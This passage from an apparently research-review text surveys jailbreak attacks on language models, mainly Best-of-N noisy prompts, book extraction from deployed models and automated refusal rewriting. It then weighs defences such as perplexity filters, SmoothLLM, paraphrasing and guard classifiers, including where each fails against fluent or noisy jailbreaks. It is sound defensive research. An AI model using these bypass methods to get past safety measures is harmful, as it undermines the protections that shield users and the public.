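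*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers fix the number of attempts before a test and report success at several points up to that number, because if they report only a single figure, they can pick a favourable one afterwards. It also warns against treating the resulting curve as a property of the model alone, since the attack and the grader affect it too.

### Deployed and newer models

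In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used Best-of-N on commercial systems in August and September 2025 to test whether the systems would reproduce copyrighted books from their training data, which their developers try to prevent. They gave each system the opening words of a book and asked it to continue.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. For the first Harry Potter book, jailbreaking Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 258 noisy attempts and jailbreaking GPT-4.1 took 5,179. The researchers then repeatedly asked each system for more. Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book almost word for word, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter. These figures come from single runs with the settings that worked best for each system, and most experiments on other books recovered no more than 10%.

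This study avoids much of the uncertainty about grading because a program can compare the output with the real book. It also shows that one successful attempt can lead to much more text than the attempt itself produces. Once Claude had begun the book, ordinary requests to continue were enough to get nearly all the rest. However, safety training guards more strongly against other harms than against reproducing a novel, so the number of attempts needed here may be a poor guide to the number needed for more dangerous requests.

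Franco reports the closest figures for the Claude models of 2026 but didn't test random noise. In Franco's strongest attack, another model reads each refusal, rewrites the request and keeps the most promising versions, using a few dozen messages at most. The attack succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% with the later Fable 5.1. An answer counted as a success only if at least four of five grading models flagged it. The strictest grader flagged 20% of the candidate answers and the most lenient 66.5%, so a different rule would have changed the rates considerably.

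Most of these successes came within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. That pattern fits some requests being easy and others very hard, but a few dozen messages are too few to tell how many of the hard ones would still fail after thousands of noisy attempts.

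## Filtering and repairing garbled prompts

A developer who runs a chat assistant can check or change each prompt before the model answers it, but many strange-looking prompts come from ordinary users. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of real messages to language models contain typing errors or grammatical noise. So two error rates matter for any defence: the share of attacks it misses and the share of legitimate prompts it blocks (its false-alarm rate).

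### Blocking improbable text

The simplest check uses a small language model to measure the prompt's perplexity, or how improbable its text is, and blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Optimised gibberish scores high because the usual search for such prompts doesn't penalise improbable text.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 prompts that each combined a harmful request with a suffix from such a search. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave nearly 90% of them a perplexity above 1,000. To set a threshold, Alon and Kamfonas used a score that counts a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm:

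F₂ = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms)

The best perplexity threshold was 997. A classifier that also used the prompt's length did better, because the suffixes made the attacks long, while many ordinary prompts with high perplexity were only a word or a short phrase. The classifier caught 355 of 359 gibberish attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which read like normal prose. Given these 27 misses, its F₂ score of 94.2% implies only one or two false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary test prompts.

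A real chat service would probably have more false alarms than that. Two-thirds of the ordinary prompts came from a single collection of training instructions, and only 4% came from people's conversations with a chatbot. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in short messages containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English, but they don't give a false-alarm rate for each kind.

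A single typing error can push a short message over the perplexity threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in AdvBench. All those requests therefore pass the filter, which is meant only to catch added gibberish. It caught at least 99% of the attacks on each of five models. A second version scored the prompt in windows of ten tokens and flagged it if any window was too improbable.

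The first version wrongly flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, with rates from 2.7% to 11.1% depending on the scoring model. The windowed version averaged 8.9%. If one prompt in 1,000 is a gibberish attack, a filter with a 6.3% false-alarm rate blocks about 63 legitimate prompts for every attack it stops. Jain and colleagues call blocking legitimate prompts on this scale untenable for a filter used alone.

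In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers set the filter's threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate on harmless emails. The filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks but poorly on readable ones. They warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may cause many false alarms. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Llama model separated optimised strings from real user queries almost perfectly, though the test covered only 128 strings from one search method.

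Readable noise is harder to filter. Scrambled letters raise perplexity, but so do typing errors, so a threshold low enough to catch the random noise of a Best-of-N attack would probably also block many prompts from people who type carelessly. Fluent jailbreaks don't raise perplexity at all. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 100 fluent jailbreaks at five thresholds, and it detected none of them at any threshold.

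### Altering copies and taking a vote

A program can also damage the prompt further, on the theory that this will disable an attack before it stops the model from understanding an ordinary question. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and an automatic judge decides whether each answer is harmful. The program then returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

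This defence works well against optimised suffixes, which are as fragile as Babel prompts. Without a defence, the suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When the defence used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, both rates fell below 1%.

Suppose that an alteration leaves an attack working 30% of the time. If the copies are independent, the chance that at least three of five stay compromised is

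10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

With eleven copies, the chance that most stay compromised falls to 8%. But if the attack still works after an alteration 70% of the time, the vote produces a harmful answer 84% of the time with five copies and 92% with eleven, because adding copies makes the more common result more likely to win.

An average survival rate can mislead here, as it can with repeated jailbreak attempts. If three in ten attacks survive every alteration and the rest survive none, 30% of the attacks will get past the vote, however many altered copies it uses.

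Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for attacks that fail exactly when at least k characters of the suffix have changed. That assumption is a reasonable simplification for optimised gibberish. In their Llama 2 attacks, the suffix averaged 95 of the prompt's 168 characters, so more than half of the random changes would fall in it. A fluent jailbreak has no such fragile part, because its meaning is still clear with a few wrong letters. Requests with scrambled spelling may still work for the same reason, if the model can understand them despite the added errors.

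Pratap and colleagues found that SmoothLLM gave no overall benefit against fluent jailbreaks. Across six open models, the average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. Four of the models refused all 100 jailbreaks without any defence, so the average mostly reflects the other two. With SmoothLLM, the rate fell from 56% to 49% on IBM's Granite 4.1 and rose from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4. The rise is statistically significant when tested alone, but it was the largest among 30 combinations of model and defence, so it may be due to chance. It could also be real, because SmoothLLM's alterations resemble the noise that Hughes and colleagues used to jailbreak models.

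SmoothLLM did better on readable attacks in the original study, where it halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4. That attack used a language model to rewrite requests, whereas Pratap and colleagues collected jailbreaks that were already public, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

The defence takes extra computing time and can lower accuracy for legitimate users. With ten copies, the model has to generate ten answers. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, a mild setting with 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that returns the answer to the original prompt when the vote comes out harmless, which removed the loss on a test of following instructions. As printed, however, this variant would also return the model's answer to an attack's original prompt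 after the model had refused the altered copies, so the description is probably incomplete.

### Rewriting the prompt

Paraphrasing replaces the user's text with another model's version of it. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase harmful requests that ended in gibberish suffixes, then passed the paraphrases to three models. The table shows how often those models complied.

| Model | Plain request | Request with suffix | Paraphrase of request with suffix |
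|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with nearly every harmful request even without the suffix. Paraphrasing therefore mostly restores the effect of whatever safety training the model already has, although ChatGPT added some protection by sometimes refusing to rewrite a harmful request.

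The quality of answers to ordinary instructions dropped by about 10% to 15%. ChatGPT sometimes answered the instruction instead of rewriting it. Vicuna then received that answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. A paraphrase can also lose important details, such as the exact wording of a contract or a line of code.

Retokenization changes the prompt less. It skips a random share of the tokenizer's merges, so the text stays the same but reaches the model in smaller pieces. At the best setting, attack success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but rose from 70% to 78% on Falcon. Vicuna also complied with more plain harmful requests, up from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the unusual tokens, so it may be another case of mismatched generalisation. Retokenization also makes ordinary users' prompts take up more tokens and the answers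 somewhat worse. Vicuna's win rate against a reference model fell from 54.4% to 47.6%.

Spelling repair recovers the plain wording of a scrambled request, which a model with good safety training is more likely to refuse. Paraphrasing, by contrast, removes gibberish that carries no request. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) combines SmoothLLM's vote with rewrites such as spelling correction, translation and summarising, because random character changes reduce performance on ordinary prompts too much.

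In tests by Pratap and colleagues, fluent jailbreaks succeeded 16.0% of the time on average with this method, slightly more than the 13.3% without a defence. A rewrite that preserves the meaning of a fluent jailbreak also preserves the harmful request. The result is little evidence about spelling repair, since fluent prompts contain few errors to correct. A fair test would use scrambled requests, both harmful and harmless, and measure how often the corrections were right. Automatic correction can replace an unusual name, a term in code or a dialect word, and someone who asks why "recieve" is wrong needs the error left in place. Showing users the corrected text would at least let them see such mistakes.

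### Reading the prompt before answering it

A model that reads garbled text well is useful to people who type badly or rely on speech recognition, but it can also read disguised harmful requests. Making the model worse at reading such text would reduce that risk but also make it less useful to those people. A developer can instead have one model decipher the prompt and judge whether it is harmful before another model answers.

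Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, tested this on Best-of-N jailbreaks. They argue that an attacker faces conflicting demands, because any prompt the answering model can understand, the screening model can understand too. Their screening model judges several times whether a prompt is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak attempt, and the program blocks the prompt if more than a third of the verdicts are "yes".

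The program blocked all 1,045 successful jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues had published, whether the screening model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B also blocked 99.8% of a sample of noisy prompts that had jailbroken it. The model could evidently recognise most of these requests as harmful or suspicious when screening them, even though it had answered them when asked directly.

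When screening 250 normal prompts, Claude blocked none and Llama blocked one, but none of these prompts contained noise. The screening models might therefore have been reacting to the noise in harmful prompts as well as the content. Llama's results hint at this, since it missed two of 159 harmful requests in plain text but none of the 1,045 published noisy ones. Armstrong and colleagues also suspect that noise makes a prompt look more suspicious. If so, the screening models might block harmless questions from people who type badly, and only a test with noisy harmless prompts would show how often.

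In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) ran such a test in Russian. They developed a small guard model, a classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe, and compared it with 34 others. Their test requests included random capitals, inserted symbols and text typed with the wrong keyboard layout. The table shows results for six of the models.

| Guard model | Harmful requests missed, clean | Harmful requests missed, altered | Harmless requests flagged, altered |
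|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 38% | 16% | 24% |

Most of these models missed more harmful requests when the text was altered. Llama Guard 4 missed fewer, but its false alarm rate rose from 7% to 24%, so it seems to have become more likely to flag altered text whether or not the request was harmful.

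The developers of HiveTraceGuard-Pro report false-alarm rates of 1.6% on clean requests and 13.9% on altered ones in a slightly different run. Comparing these figures exaggerates the effect of the alterations, because most of the clean requests were not used in the altered set. The rate was already 5.3% on the clean originals of the altered requests. It was highest, at 26.2%, for requests in the wrong keyboard layout, an easy mistake for people who switch between Russian and English.

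Training changes that helped HiveTraceGuard-Pro catch more altered harmful requests repeatedly made it block more altered harmless ones, and vice versa. Oblakov and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was the training data or the model's small size. Their comparison suggests size matters, since the 8B versions of both Qwen3Guard and YuFeng made fewer errors of each kind than the 0.6B versions. They wrote the Russian test set and used it while developing HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which may favour that model but shouldn't affect comparisons within the other two families.

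Larger classifiers also helped with clean but difficult text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports false alarms on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in the much harder GPQA. Among classifiers that let through the same share of attacks, larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions. A more capable classifier can better distinguish a dangerous question from a merely technical one, and it may also do so better when the text is damaged.

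Typing errors also affect detectors that use the answering model's internal activity. David and colleagues trained one on Llama-3.1-8B's activity at the last token of the user's message. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 97.4% of malicious prompts, but only 85.4% when each message had about three ordinary typos, such as a neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. The disturbance faded within a few tokens, so adding a short fixed text after the message and measuring the activity there recovered 95% of the loss.

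Thresholds chosen on clean text can fail on noisy text, as they did for Brom and Weigang, so developers should set them using text as messy as what users send. Even well-written additions can change a guard model's decision. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), guard models reversed their decisions on about 14% of safe questions when the prompt included five retrieved documents.

### Checking the answer

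A guard model can also check the answer, which is usually in ordinary prose even when the prompt was garbled. The guard then doesn't have to read the garbled text, but it can also raise false alarms. Oblakov and colleagues tested their guard model on 156 replies to jailbreak attempts, held out until development was finished. It missed 22% of the harmful replies and flagged 40 of the 71 harmless ones, including 22 of 40 refusals. On an earlier test set, it had flagged only 4.3% of harmless replies. The new replies continued role-play scenes from the jailbreaks, so the model may have reacted to their style. They were also labelled as user messages, which they wouldn't be in the model's intended use.

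A false alarm does less harm if it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released classifier, outputs its confidence and the rule a prompt may break, so developers can block clear cases and send doubtful ones to a larger classifier or a person. Jain and colleagues similarly suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags. At their average false-alarm rate, about 94% of ordinary prompts would then reach the model unchanged.
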